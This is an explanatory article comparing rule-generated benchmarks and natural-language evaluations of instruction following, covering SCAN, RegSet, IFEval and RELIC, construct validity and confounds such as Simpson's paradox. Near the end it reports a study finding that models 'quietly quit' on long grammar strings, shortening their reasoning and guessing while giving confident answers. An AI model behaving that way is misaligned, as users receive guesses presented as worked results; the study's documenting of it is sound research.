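# Synthetic benchmarks and natural-language evaluation of instruction following: what each can and cannot show

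## Two ways of testing whether a model follows instructions

People mostly give language models work by describing a task in ordinary words, often with conditions on length or format. Instruction following means doing a task correctly from a description of it. Researchers test this ability in two ways. In a synthetic benchmark, a program generates the test items from explicit rules, so the researcher knows each item's properties and correct answer in advance. In a natural-language evaluation, the instructions are in ordinary language, and the responses are graded by people, by another language model or against written criteria.

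One failed response shows why researchers want both kinds of test. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a prompt that combined a request for exactly three names for a black and white dog, as bullet points, with a word problem about balloons. The model listed Oreo, Panda and Domino, then worked through the balloon arithmetic in four more lines, each starting with a dash, and got the right answer. A checker (a program that decides whether a response is correct or meets a stated condition) counted seven list items instead of three and failed the response.

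Mittal classifies this as forgetting, meaning that the model dropped the condition when it moved on to the arithmetic. But the model may instead have taken "exactly 3" to apply only to the dog names. Many people would read the request that way, and on that reading the response is fine and the grader is wrong.

A model can also fail because it lacks knowledge. In another of Mittal's cases, Llama-3.3-70B had to name the stand that holds a ship's compass, using only capital letters. It first answered "BIMINI", which is a boat's awning, and then gave the right word as "Binnacle", mostly in lower case. The format checker caught the lower-case letters, but the gap in knowledge went unrecorded because the right word appeared in the reply. Or a model can understand a request but make a mistake in carrying it out. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026)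 asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted, counted and revised, but two of the three pairs of sentences that should have matched still differed by one word. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order.

A model can fail a test because it lacks knowledge, misreads the instruction, makes a mistake in carrying it out or forgets a condition, or because the grader reads the instruction differently. These causes need different remedies, but each can produce the same "fail". Researchers can sort failures by hand. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) describes 50 failed cases that were inspected and found to be mostly errors of reasoning and errors in the specified output. *LogicIF* (2025) distinguishes between misreading instructions, executing steps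 wrongly and losing track of variables. Such sorting depends on what a reader can infer from the finished text.

The other method is to change one thing in a request and compare the responses. Mittal ran the same requests with and without an added task. Adding one arithmetic problem reduced the share of DeepSeek-V3.1's responses that met the format condition from 89.3% to 78.5%. The model usually met the conditions without the added task, so simple inability cannot explain the drop. Disagreement about what the instruction covers could still explain part of it, as the dog names show.

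### Learning from examples and learning from descriptions

The older way to get a machine to do a language task is to train it on labelled examples. To sort product reviews, researchers collect thousands of them, people mark each one positive or negative, and a model learns the pattern. In *Learning from Task Descriptions*, Weller, Lourie and colleagues (2020) noted that the people marking the examples work from a written description of the task, which the researchers then discard. Weller and colleagues proposed giving that description to the model. Instruction learning means training a model on some described tasks so that it can do new ones from their descriptions alone.

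*What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?* (Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) defines instruction learning formally. There is an instruction language R and a set of tasks T = {t_1, …, t_m}. Each task t_j has a description r_j, written in R, and a set D_j of input–output pairs (x_ji, y_ji). The researcher splits T into non-overlapping sets of training and test tasks. In training, the model gets the description and the pairs for each training task. At test time, it gets only the description r_j and an input x_ji from a test task, and must produce the output y_ji.

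*Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) illustrates the split with ZEST, a dataset that Weller and colleagues built. One training task has the description "Are mountain bikes allowed at this national park?" and twenty paragraphs about different parks, each paired with its answer. A test task might ask whether a park has fish that live in caves, a question the model has never seen answered. Finlayson and colleagues argue that success is possible because descriptions have parts, which a model can learn in training and later combine in new ways.

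The same notation covers related methods. Ordinary learning from examples has a single task, used for both training and testing, and an empty description. People now use general-purpose models that are already trained, giving them descriptions as prompts but no input–output pairs for training. In this last case, evaluators seldom know everything the model trained on, so they cannot be sure which tasks are new to it.

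### From formal languages to ordinary requests

Test designs differ in how tightly the researcher controls the instruction. In the most artificial designs, the instruction need not be in a human language. Finlayson and colleagues used regular expressions, a notation for describing sets of strings. The expression `a*b` stands for any number of a's followed by one b, so it takes no human judgment to determine that the string aab matches and aaa does not.

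*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 navigation commands that a small grammar builds from 13 English words. Every command has exactly one translation into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means two left turns, a jump and three walks. Finlayson and colleagues point out that SCAN fits the formal set-up either as one task (translate the command) with thousands of inputs, or as thousands of tasks, each with a description and no separate input.

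A third design starts from a natural request and adds a constraint, meaning a condition on the response that a program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents IFEval, a benchmark that includes a prompt to say who built the first artificial ice rink in fewer than 487 words. The checker counts the words but does not check whether the answer is correct. It therefore measures constraint satisfaction, the share of constraints (or of prompts with all their constraints) that pass the check. It does not measure response quality, meaning how well the response answers the underlying request.

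Natural-language evaluation relies on a grader's judgment. Zhou and colleagues give "write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction with no clear standard. Researchers have responses to such instructions graded by human raters or by an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's response. They may also supply a rubric, a list of written criteria for one prompt, and the grader marks each criterion as met or not met. Much of what people ask of models can only be tested this way. These requests can also be ambiguous, with several reasonable readings that call for different responses, or underspecified, leaving out something the person cares about.

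Real benchmarks don't fit neatly into either category. Zhou and colleagues randomly appended constraints to simple requests, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, then edited the prompts by hand. A program assembles all of Vasileva's prompts, though they read as plain English.

The word "synthetic" is ambiguous, because researchers also apply it to items that a language model has written. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025), for example, uses it for new instructions that a model composes from a few seed prompts. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes rule-generated data, which come from templates, grammars or logic programs, from model-generated data, which cost more, are harder to verify and may overlap with what a model has already learned. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found model-written items in 31.2% of the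 445 language-model benchmarks they reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*.

Only rule-generated items have an answer that follows from their construction, and even then the program has to be correct. Vasileva audited the checkers of an earlier version of the benchmark and found that 106 of 189 generated logic puzzles had more than one valid solution, although the checker accepted only one solution for each.

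### What can go wrong between a score and a conclusion

A checker applies its rule the same way every time, but the rule can fail to capture what the instruction means. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the sentence in bold fails a simple text match, because the formatting adds asterisks. In Vasileva's audit, models wrote whole essays without the letter j, but failed because they added a note saying that they had avoided the letter "j". Checker errors of all kinds accounted for about a tenth of the failures in that audit, and Vasileva corrected many of them before the final analysis.

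Even when the checker is right, a result can have a confound, a second property that varies with the one under study and could explain the result. Vasileva wanted to know whether models do worse as the number of constraints in a prompt grows, but prompts with more constraints might also contain harder ones. Vasileva therefore measured how often models met each constraint on its own, and found no significant difference in average difficulty between short and long lists. This check is easy when a program has built every prompt and recorded what went into it.

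Such checks are harder with natural instructions. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) had models decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts described this task properly, while others were misleading or inserted an irrelevant remark about overcooking bonito flakes in a soup stock. Given a few solved examples, the models learned just as fast with the irrelevant remark as with the proper instruction. Without examples, only the most broadly trained version of the model T0 distinguished between all the kinds of prompt. These models are old now, but a correct answer to a natural instruction still does not prove that the model used the instruction.

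Researchers can build controls into natural-language tests too. Weller and colleagues changed single words in their task descriptions, so that a question about hiking to a waterfall became one about hiking to a canyon. A model that ignores the description will miss the difference.

Test results also depend on how the test items relate to the training items. In-distribution test items are drawn from the same source and in the same way as the training items. Out-of-distribution items differ from them in some way, ideally one the researcher has chosen. When Lake and Baroni split the SCAN commands at random, their best network got 99.8% of the test commands right, which alone would have suggested that the networks had mastered the language. When they trained on commands needing up to 22 actions and tested on longer ones, the best result was 20.8%. In the hardest version, the networks were trained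 on "jump" only by itself and on other verbs in every combination, then tested on commands such as "jump twice". The best network got 1.2% right.

All of these problems concern construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces its original formulation to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who in 1955 required that tests of the same ability agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) measure agreement by concurrence, the correlation between the scores that two benchmarks give to the same models.

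A tightly controlled benchmark is not necessarily valid. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN does not always capture the kind of generalization it was built to test. Models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reverse task of recovering the command from the actions. Benchmark builders also do not always check validity. Bean and colleagues found evidence for construct validity in only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed.

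### From SCAN to IFEval

In Lake and Baroni's 2018 paper, networks learned one small artificial language from scratch. ZEST, published by Weller and colleagues in 2020, used ordinary English and tested models already trained on a great deal of it. Each task came with about twenty passages, and a model received credit for the task only if it did well enough across the whole set. The best model, built on Google's T5, scored 12%, compared with an estimated 42% for people.

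Large training collections followed. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions and trained a model, FLAN, on them. They held out whole families of tasks at a time so that the test tasks would be new to the model. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets without any solved examples in the prompt. Training on the same tasks without the instructions worked much worse, so the wording mattered during training, regardless of what Webson and Pavlick found about prompt wording after training. T0, the model from *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

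*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) gathered 1,616 tasks with written instructions from 88 contributors. The paper's 11-billion-parameter model outscored OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 points on unseen English tasks. The score measured how much a response's wording overlapped with a reference answer, which is a rough guide when many different answers would be acceptable.

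IFEval was released in 2023, when people were already giving chat models open-ended requests that no reference answer could fully cover. Zhou and colleagues built it from 541 prompts, using only 25 types of constraint that a program could check. GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) describes how later benchmarks, including FollowBench, ComplexBench and IFBench, added more varied constraints and harder combinations. Vasileva tested fifteen models on prompts with up to twelve constraints each. The best model, GPT-5.5, met 79.8% of the individual constraints but met every constraint in only 64.2% of the prompts. Developers also use checkers in training, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the checker's result is the reward.

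## Regular expressions as instructions: a fully controlled experiment

IFEval's checkers make the added constraints exact, but its requests are still in English. Finlayson and colleagues formally defined instruction learning for an experiment in which each instruction is a regular expression instead of an English request. Each input is a string of a's and b's, and the model answers "True" if the expression matches the string and "False" if it does not. After training on expressions such as `a*b`, the model has to apply new ones such as `(a*b)*`, which matches aabab but not aba.

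The experiment uses regular expressions instead of English because English is so complex that it is hard to tell which kinds of instructions a model can learn to interpret. A program can measure a regular expression's length, how many strings it matches and how much a reader has to keep track of.

### How to read a regular expression

A regular expression combines letters using three operators. Concatenation joins expressions in sequence, so `ab` matches only the string ab. Union, written `|`, matches either alternative, so `a|ba` matches only a and ba. The star repeats the letter or group just before it any number of times, including zero, so `a*` matches the empty string, a, aa and so on. Parentheses form groups, so `(ab)*` matches any number of repetitions of ab, while `ab*` matches one a followed by any number of b's.

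The set of strings that an expression matches is its language. Two different expressions can have the same language. For example, `a*` and `aa*|(aa)*` both match every string made only of a's. Some properties, such as the number of matching strings, therefore depend only on the language, while others, such as the number of operators, depend on how the expression is written.

Any language of this kind also has a simple machine, called a finite automaton, that recognizes it. The machine reads a string one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. To recognize strings with an even number of a's, it needs two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even". Each a moves it to the other state, and each b leaves it where it is. If it finishes in "even", the string matches. On abba, for example, the first a moves it to "odd", the two b's change nothing, and the last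 a moves it back to "even".

Each language has exactly one automaton with the fewest possible states, apart from how the states are named. In the experiment, a program can tell whether two expressions have the same language by comparing their minimal automata. The states that a string passes through in the minimal automaton also give a rough measure of how much a reader has to remember along the way.

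### Pulling properties apart

Both `(aa)*` and `(b|ab*a)*` require an even number of a's. `(aa)*` repeats a pair of a's, so it matches only strings of a's whose length is even. `(b|ab*a)*` repeats a block that is either a single b or two a's with any number of b's between them, so it matches every string of a's and b's with an even number of a's, wherever the a's fall.

Among strings of up to 14 symbols, `(aa)*` matches 8 and `(b|ab*a)*` matches 16,384. The 8 are the runs of a's with even length from 0 to 14. The second expression matches every string of a's and b's with an even number of a's. That is half of the strings at each length from 1 upwards, plus the empty string, which gives 1 + (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^13) = 2^14. If a model did well on one expression and badly on the other, the need to track whether the number of a's is even could not explain the difference, because both expressions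 require it.

Computer scientists call both of these languages non-starfree. A language is starfree if it can be described using only union, concatenation and complement, where the complement of a language is the set of all strings outside it. Some starfree languages are still usually written with a star. For example, `a*` is the complement of the set of strings that contain a b, and `(ab)*` is the set of strings that do not start with b, do not end with a and never have the same letter twice in a row. No such description exists for `(aa)*`. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) explains that a regular language is non-starfree exactly when recognizing it involves counting in a cycle, as in even, odd, even, odd.

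This makes `(ab)*` and `(aa)*` a useful pair. Each has two operators, matches 8 strings of up to 14 symbols, and has a minimal automaton with three states, but only `(ab)*` is starfree. The earlier pair is less closely matched, because `(aa)*` has two operators and `(b|ab*a)*` has five. To vary the number of matching strings while keeping the number of operators fixed, one could compare `(aaaa)*` with `((a|b)(a|b))*`, which matches all strings of even length. Both are non-starfree and have four operators, but they match 4 and 21,845 strings.

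Comparisons like these isolate a cause by changing one property while keeping possible confounds the same. They are hard to arrange in English because lengthening an instruction, for example, changes its words and often its meaning. With regular expressions, a program can compute the properties and search for expressions that differ in only one. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) gives the same reason for using generated arithmetic problems. Its experiments change only the mix of difficulty levels and keep the task, model and training procedure fixed, which is difficult to do with natural text.

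Regular expressions also rule out two of the usual explanations for a failed response, because the task requires no knowledge of the world and a grader cannot read the instruction differently from the person who wrote it. Other explanations are still hard to separate. For example, a researcher cannot tell from a wrong "True" whether the model misread the expression or understood it and then lost count partway through the string.

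### Building the dataset and scoring the model

Finlayson and colleagues built their dataset, RegSet, by generating expressions in order of size, from single letters up to expressions with six operators. For each expression they computed the minimal automaton, and they dropped the expression if its language had already appeared. Every language therefore appears once, in a form with as few operators as possible. Without this step, equivalent expressions for a few simple languages would have filled the sample, and a test expression could have described the same language as a training expression.

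They then drew about the same number of expressions at each size, where enough were available. Few languages need fewer than four operators, so the training set has only 55 expressions that small, and 315 each with four, five and six operators. Each of these 1,000 expressions comes with 20 strings of at most 15 symbols, half of them matching where possible. The test set has 500 expressions for languages that do not occur in training, with an average of about 200 strings each. That is enough to judge the model on most expressions individually, although languages with few matching strings have far fewer test strings than average.

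The model was ByT5-Large, a 1.2-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 that reads text one character at a time. Most language models read text in larger chunks, which could split a string like aabba in unhelpful places. The researchers trained ByT5 further on RegSet to output "True" or "False" when given an expression and a string. Before this training, it did no better than guessing. Neither did GPT-3 with solved examples in its prompt, even after the researchers rewrote the expressions to be closer to English.

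To score the model, one can work out its accuracy on each expression r, written acc(r), and take the average. The trouble with this mean accuracy is that it hides how the errors are spread. If a model gets 90% on one expression and 50% on another, its mean is 70%, the same as for a model that gets 70% on both. But the first model has more or less learned one of the two instructions, and the second has learned neither. The researchers therefore relied on a measure they called perf@k, the share of expressions on which the model reaches an accuracy of at least k percent:

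perf@k = (1/n) Σ_r 1[acc(r) ≥ k%]

Here n is the number of expressions, and 1[…] is 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The main measure was perf@90, which is stricter than mean accuracy because an expression on which the model is 89% accurate counts as zero. A random guesser, for example, has a mean accuracy of 50% but a perf@90 of zero. Since a program computed every answer, there are no labelling errors, and a model that had fully learned the notation would score 100% on either measure.

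On the test set, ByT5's mean accuracy was 97.1%, but it scored below 90% on 52 of the 500 expressions, giving a perf@90 of 89.6%. It got every string right for 69.9% of the expressions.

### Which expressions were hard

The model reached 90% accuracy on 91.9% of the starfree expressions but on only 71.9% of the others. Those two rates and the overall figure imply that the test set had only about 57 non-starfree expressions, so the second rate is rough. It does agree with earlier work by Hahn (2019), who argued on mathematical grounds in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that transformers, which include ByT5 and almost all current language models, have trouble with cyclic counting. His main example was PARITY, the set of strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s, which is the language of `(b|ab*a)*` in different letters.

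Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) found similar results with very small transformers in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, which trained networks on one language at a time. On `(aa)*`, their transformers scored 100% on one group of test strings and 0% on another, so they had not learned the general rule. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a string step by step and updates a memory as it goes, scored 100% on both groups. Finlayson and colleagues added evidence from a large model that had to interpret a new expression each time.

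The theory does not predict exactly how well a model should do on RegSet. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) proves that one idealized version of ByT5's architecture recognizes only starfree languages in which the order of the letters makes no difference, yet the real ByT5 handled many languages outside that class. Such proofs cover strings of any length, whereas RegSet's strings have at most 15 symbols, so a model can do well without a general method of counting.

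The size of the language mattered more. Finlayson and colleagues divided the languages at 64 matching strings, and perf@90 was 95.1% below that size and 57.5% above it. The count covers strings of up to 14 symbols in the preprint and up to 15 in the published paper, but both give the same two rates. The researchers suggest that small languages are easier to approximate with simple patterns, and `(aa)*` illustrates how that could happen. A model that ignored the even-length rule and accepted any string of a's would be wrong only about odd runs such as aaa. Most other non-matching strings contain a b, so this model could still score above 90%. No such shortcut works for `(b|ab*a)*`, because changing any one letter of a string changes the answer. Finlayson and colleagues also propose that large languages resemble imprecise instructions. That claim goes further, since a regular expression determines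 the answer for every string, no matter how many strings match.

The number of operators had a smaller effect. The model learned 80.3% of the expressions with six operators and 95.2% of those with fewer, according to the published paper, the conference slides and the table in the preprint. The preprint's text gives 92.9% for the second figure. Finlayson and colleagues call the drop modest, though at 15 points it is not far from the 20-point gap between starfree and non-starfree languages.

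The last property depends on the string as well as the expression. For each string, the researchers counted how many different states of the minimal automaton it passes through. Under `(b|ab*a)*`, the count never exceeds two, however long the string. The expression `aaaaa` is starfree and matches only one string, but that string passes through six states. Accuracy fell as the number of states rose. The researchers' explanation is that with more states, the right way to treat the next letter depends more on the letters before it.

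They also tried a measure they called ambiguity, which was meant as a counterpart to the count of states. It counts how many parts of the expression a letter could belong to as one reads along. For example, if the string is abb and the expression is `a|ab|abb`, the first a could belong to any of the three alternatives. This measure did not predict which strings were hard.

### An effect that disappeared

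Another property that looked important at first was whether a test item contained a small structure that never occurred in training. Earlier in 2022, Bogin, Gupta and Berant had proposed in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* that such items are hard. In five datasets where models translate sentences into formal representations of their meaning, this rule was much better than the alternatives at predicting which items models would get right.

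RegSet allows a direct test of the idea. The expression `(a|bba)*` contains the smaller expressions `a|bba`, `bba`, `bb`, `ba`, `a` and `b`. A program can check whether each of these occurs anywhere in the training expressions and label those that do not as unseen. Finlayson and colleagues found that the model learned 95.9% of the test expressions with no unseen parts and 87.5% of those with at least one. On its face, that supports the proposal. (The figures do not quite fit together. The paper puts the share of test expressions with unseen parts at 33.4%, and with that share the two rates would average about 93%, not the overall 89.6%.)

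But expressions with unseen parts also tend to have more operators. An expression with six operators contains more parts than one with four, and some of those parts are long enough that they are unlikely to appear in the 1,000 training expressions. Expressions with more operators are harder anyway, so they would lower the average of the "unseen" group even if the unseen parts added no difficulty.

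Suppose a model learns 95% of 200 expressions with five operators and 80% of 200 with six, and that unseen parts make no difference to either rate. Suppose also that 20 of the five-operator expressions and 120 of the six-operator ones have unseen parts. The model then learns 19 + 96 = 115 of the 140 expressions with unseen parts, or 82%, and 171 + 64 = 235 of the other 260, or 90%. Unseen parts appear to lower the success rate by eight percentage points, but the whole difference arises because the group with unseen parts contains more six-operator expressions.

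To check for this, the researchers grouped the expressions by number of operators (four, five or six) and compared those with and without unseen parts within each group. The gap disappeared and, according to the published paper, even reversed. This is called Simpson's paradox, where a pattern in the combined data vanishes or changes direction within the groups that make it up.

The result does not refute Bogin and colleagues' findings about their own datasets. RegSet has only two letters and three operators, and the model saw all of them many times in training. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that this may be why it handled new combinations without difficulty. Translating sentences involves far more building blocks, some of which a model may have seen only a few times.

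Generating the data by program made the mistake easy to find, because the number of operators was recorded for every expression, but it did not prevent the mistake. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, demonstrate the same danger in another experiment with artificial languages. They wanted to know how many examples of something a model needs to learn it. They generated training strings from automata that choose each step at random with set probabilities, and the model had to learn one small part of the automaton, such as when to produce a particular letter.

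The usual method is to generate many datasets, count how often the letter happens to occur in each, and compare that count with how well the model learned it. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues also used a second method, fixing the number of occurrences in advance for each automaton. With automata of 50 states, the usual method showed the model's error growing with the number of occurrences, up to about 250. When the researchers fixed the number, the error fell as examples were added. The results differed because the automata that happened to produce few occurrences were also easier to learn.

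For most of the RegSet comparisons, Finlayson and colleagues sorted a sample of expressions into groups and compared the groups. They held the number of operators fixed when they looked at unseen parts, but they report no similar check for the other properties, which overlap. Every finite language is starfree, so non-starfree languages are all infinite and probably contain more strings of up to 14 symbols than the typical RegSet language, which contains 8. Some of the 20-point gap for starfreeness may therefore be due to size, and some of the 38-point gap for size may be due to starfreeness. Comparing pairs like `(ab)*` and `(aa)*` could show how much each contributes, and the notation makes such pairs easy to produce.

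### Hard RegSet

Finlayson and colleagues used their findings to build a harder dataset. Each expression had to meet three criteria: its language is non-starfree, it has more than 64 matching strings, and each string passes through more than four states of the minimal automaton. Neither of the two earlier even-and-odd expressions qualifies, because `(aa)*` matches too few strings and the minimal automaton for `(b|ab*a)*` has only two states.

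Applying the criteria to the original test set left 785 pairs of expression and string, from 16 expressions, and the model's mean accuracy on them was 72.2%. It did worst on `b|(a|(a|b)b)*`, with 34%. This expression matches the string b and any string that starts with an even number of b's (including zero). The starred part builds strings out of the blocks a, ab and bb, and everything from the first a onward can be divided into such blocks, so only the b's before it matter. The strings that pass through more than four states are those that begin with at least three b's and contain an a later on. For those strings, the whole task is to tell whether the number of b's at the start is even or odd, and random guessing would be right about half the time.

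Hard RegSet consists of newly generated expressions and strings that meet the three criteria. Its training, validation and test sets are as large as those of the original dataset, Exploration RegSet. The table gives Finlayson and colleagues' results, in percent, for each combination of the two datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on | Mean accuracy | perf@80 | perf@90 | perf@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
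| Exploration | Exploration | 97.1 | 96.4 | 89.6 | 69.9 |
| Hard | Hard | 88.9 | 81.6 | 65.6 | 15.2 |
| Exploration | Hard | 77.2 | 52.8 | 23.4 | 2.0 |
| Hard | Exploration | 66.8 | 29.3 | 11.0 | 3.8 |

Some benchmarks offer only a hard test set. With that design, the researchers would have had only the 23.4% in the third row, and they could not have told whether the expressions were hard in themselves or the model failed because they were unlike anything in its training. A hard training set drawn in the same way as the hard test set removes the second explanation. Training on it raised perf@90 on the same test to 65.6%, so unfamiliarity accounted for a large part of the failure. The score was still 24 points below the 89.6% that the model achieved on the original dataset. Training and test items matched in both cases, so a mismatch between them cannot explain the remaining gap.

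It is less clear which property makes these expressions hard. The researchers left the number of operators out of their criteria because its effect was small, but the hard expressions still have more operators: 6.0 on average, the maximum the dataset allows, compared with 4.9 in the original training set. The strings are also longer, at 10.5 symbols instead of 7.6. Hard RegSet shows that expressions with this combination of properties are hard for ByT5. Separating the effects of each property would require datasets that change one at a time.

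The last row of the table is perhaps the most surprising. After training on the hard expressions, the model learned only 11.0% of the original ones, most of which are simpler. Both datasets use the same two letters and three operators, and someone who could work out `b|(a|(a|b)b)*` would easily work out `ab|b`. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the 65.6% on Hard RegSet is not good evidence that the model had learned what the operators mean. It had probably learned something narrower that works for large, non-starfree languages. For example, the hard training set contains no finite languages, so the model was not trained on any expression that matches only a few short strings.

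### How far the results reach

All of these scores come from one model with one kind of training. Finlayson and colleagues did not test larger models, such as the 11-billion-parameter T5, and they note that such models might behave differently on Hard RegSet. They also think they probably missed some properties that affect difficulty, since ByT5 learned 15.2% of the hard expressions perfectly even though those expressions met every criterion for difficulty.

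Their conclusions about ordinary instructions are hypotheses, which they acknowledge they did not test in English. They expect English instructions to be harder when the task involves tracking something like whether a count is even or odd, when the instruction is less precise or combines many smaller instructions, and when each step depends on a long record of earlier steps. Regular expressions can be put into English, if clumsily, so a first test could have kept the same tasks and changed only the language of the instructions. The trial with GPT-3 and reworded expressions came close to this, but GPT-3 did no better than guessing throughout, so the trial could not show whether some expressions were harder than others.

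*MLRegTest* (2023), a later and larger collection, covers 1,800 regular languages, sorted by the complexity of the logical formula needed to describe them. It provides labelled strings for each language, so it tests how well a system learns a language from examples, while RegSet tests whether a model can interpret a description it has never seen.

Language models have also improved a great deal since 2022. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) prompted models with the expression `ab(abc)+`, where the plus sign means one or more repetitions, and asked whether it matched each of 100 strings. The researchers made about half of the strings by changing a letter at random in a matching string. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-5 got all 100 right without training on the task. The older GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct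 got 67%.

This expression is easy by RegSet's standards because its language is starfree and it matches only four strings of up to 14 symbols. Gupta and colleagues included it only to check that the models could read strings of letters. In their main experiment, the models saw 30 strings from an unknown language and had to complete another string so that it belonged to the same language. GPT-4o and o3-mini scored below the median of the models tested on this task, so their perfect scores with a stated rule did not carry over to working out a rule from examples. A single expression cannot show whether cyclic counting and large languages are still hard for models like these. Testing that requires many generated rules of varying difficulty, as in the later benchmark RELIC.

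## Generated rules given to general-purpose models

ByT5 learned to interpret regular expressions by training on a thousand of them. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well eight general-purpose models apply rules given in the prompt, with no training on the task. As in RegSet, the task is to decide whether a string belongs to a language, but RELIC describes the language with a context-free grammar.

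A context-free grammar is a list of rewriting rules. One starts from the symbol S and replaces placeholders according to the rules until only ordinary symbols are left. In RELIC, each rule turns a placeholder into either two placeholders or one symbol. Here is a grammar with three rules:

```
S → A A
A → A A
A → a
```

One derivation of the string aaa is S ⇒ A A ⇒ A A A ⇒ a A A ⇒ a a A ⇒ a a a. The second step replaces the first A with two A's, although replacing the second A would lead to the same string. This grammar generates every string of two or more a's, but not the single letter a, because S always becomes two A's and each produces at least one letter.

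A model can accept a string once it finds one derivation, but to reject the string it has to establish that there is none. That is easy with three rules, but RELIC's grammars can have hundreds, written with symbols like NT97 and t75, and most strings can be split in many places. Unlike regular expressions, context-free grammars can describe nesting to any depth, such as brackets inside brackets. Programming languages and human sentences both have nested structure, so Petty and colleagues consider these grammars a better stand-in for real instructions.

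### Design and results

Petty and colleagues generated about 1,000 grammars that varied in the number of symbols, the number of placeholders and the number of rules of each of two kinds. They kept the 200 grammars in which these four quantities were least correlated. This reduces the kind of overlap that made some of the RegSet comparisons hard to interpret. Some overlap is unavoidable because, for example, a grammar with many symbols needs many rules to produce them.

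For each grammar and each length from 1 to 50, the researchers aimed for ten strings that the grammar generates and ten that it does not. The strings it does not generate are random sequences of the grammar's symbols, which are easier to reject than near misses. The published code can also produce near misses, but the researchers saved them for testing stronger models because scores were already low.

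| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 63.4 |
| o4-mini | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 54.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9 |

Random guessing would score 50%, because the researchers gave equal weight to strings that belong to the language and strings that do not. Without this weighting, a model could have raised its score by favouring one answer. GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini answered "Yes" to nearly all strings of 50 symbols, while GPT-4.1 answered "No" to most strings, regardless of length.

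Most models did well on small grammars and short strings. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of rules that produce two placeholders, and all the models were at or near chance as that number approached 500. Longer strings also lowered accuracy, with the steepest drop somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model.

The bottom three rows of the table warrant some caution. Petty and colleagues capped the responses of the two Gemma models at 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) and those of the DeepSeek model at 2,048, but set no cap for OpenAI's models. The DeepSeek model reasons at length before answering, so the cap may have kept it from reaching some correct answers. The researchers also trained the Gemma models on half of the grammars, with correct answers, and found no measurable improvement. They take this as a sign that the models' main problem was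 not misunderstanding the task in the prompt.

### What the known cost of the task adds

The running time of the standard methods for this task grows in proportion to G × ℓ³, where G is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string, so checking a string of 50 symbols takes about 125 times as much work as checking one of 10. According to Petty and colleagues, the number of reasoning steps a language model would need grows at least as fast as G × ℓ^1.7 and at most as fast as G × ℓ^6. Even the lower limit implies about 15 times as many steps for 50 symbols as for 10.

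The models' reasoning grew far less than that. It got longer at first, peaked at around a tenth of the maximum length, and then got shorter as the strings kept growing. To find out what had changed, the researchers had GPT-5 classify the responses of the three GPT-4.1 models as rule-based if they gave a full derivation or properly ruled one out, and as heuristic if they argued from what seemed likely. The share of rule-based responses peaked on short strings, then fell quickly at about the string length where the reasoning stopped growing. In a check on 62 responses, GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human graders 83% of the time.

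OpenAI does not show the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token counts rose and fell in the same way. Petty and colleagues conclude that these models must also have switched to guessing, which they call "quiet quitting". The shorter reasoning could have been read as a sign of efficiency if we didn't know how much computation the problems require.

The argument is stronger for strings that belong to the language than for strings that don't. The limits describe how the work grows in the hardest cases, and some strings outside the language can be rejected quickly. For example, if no string in the language begins with a given string's first symbol, that string can be rejected without reading the rest. Random strings may often contain giveaways of this kind. Strings in the language offer no such shortcut, because in this type of grammar a derivation of ℓ symbols always takes 2ℓ − 1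 steps (five for aaa). A model that writes less as these strings get longer cannot be writing out full derivations.

Final answers alone would not have revealed the switch to guessing, since a guess is right about half the time. In one case, the DeepSeek model treated the task as a search for the symbol t27, which appeared in neither the string nor the grammar. It did not find t27 and answered "No", which was correct.

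### New items, familiar methods

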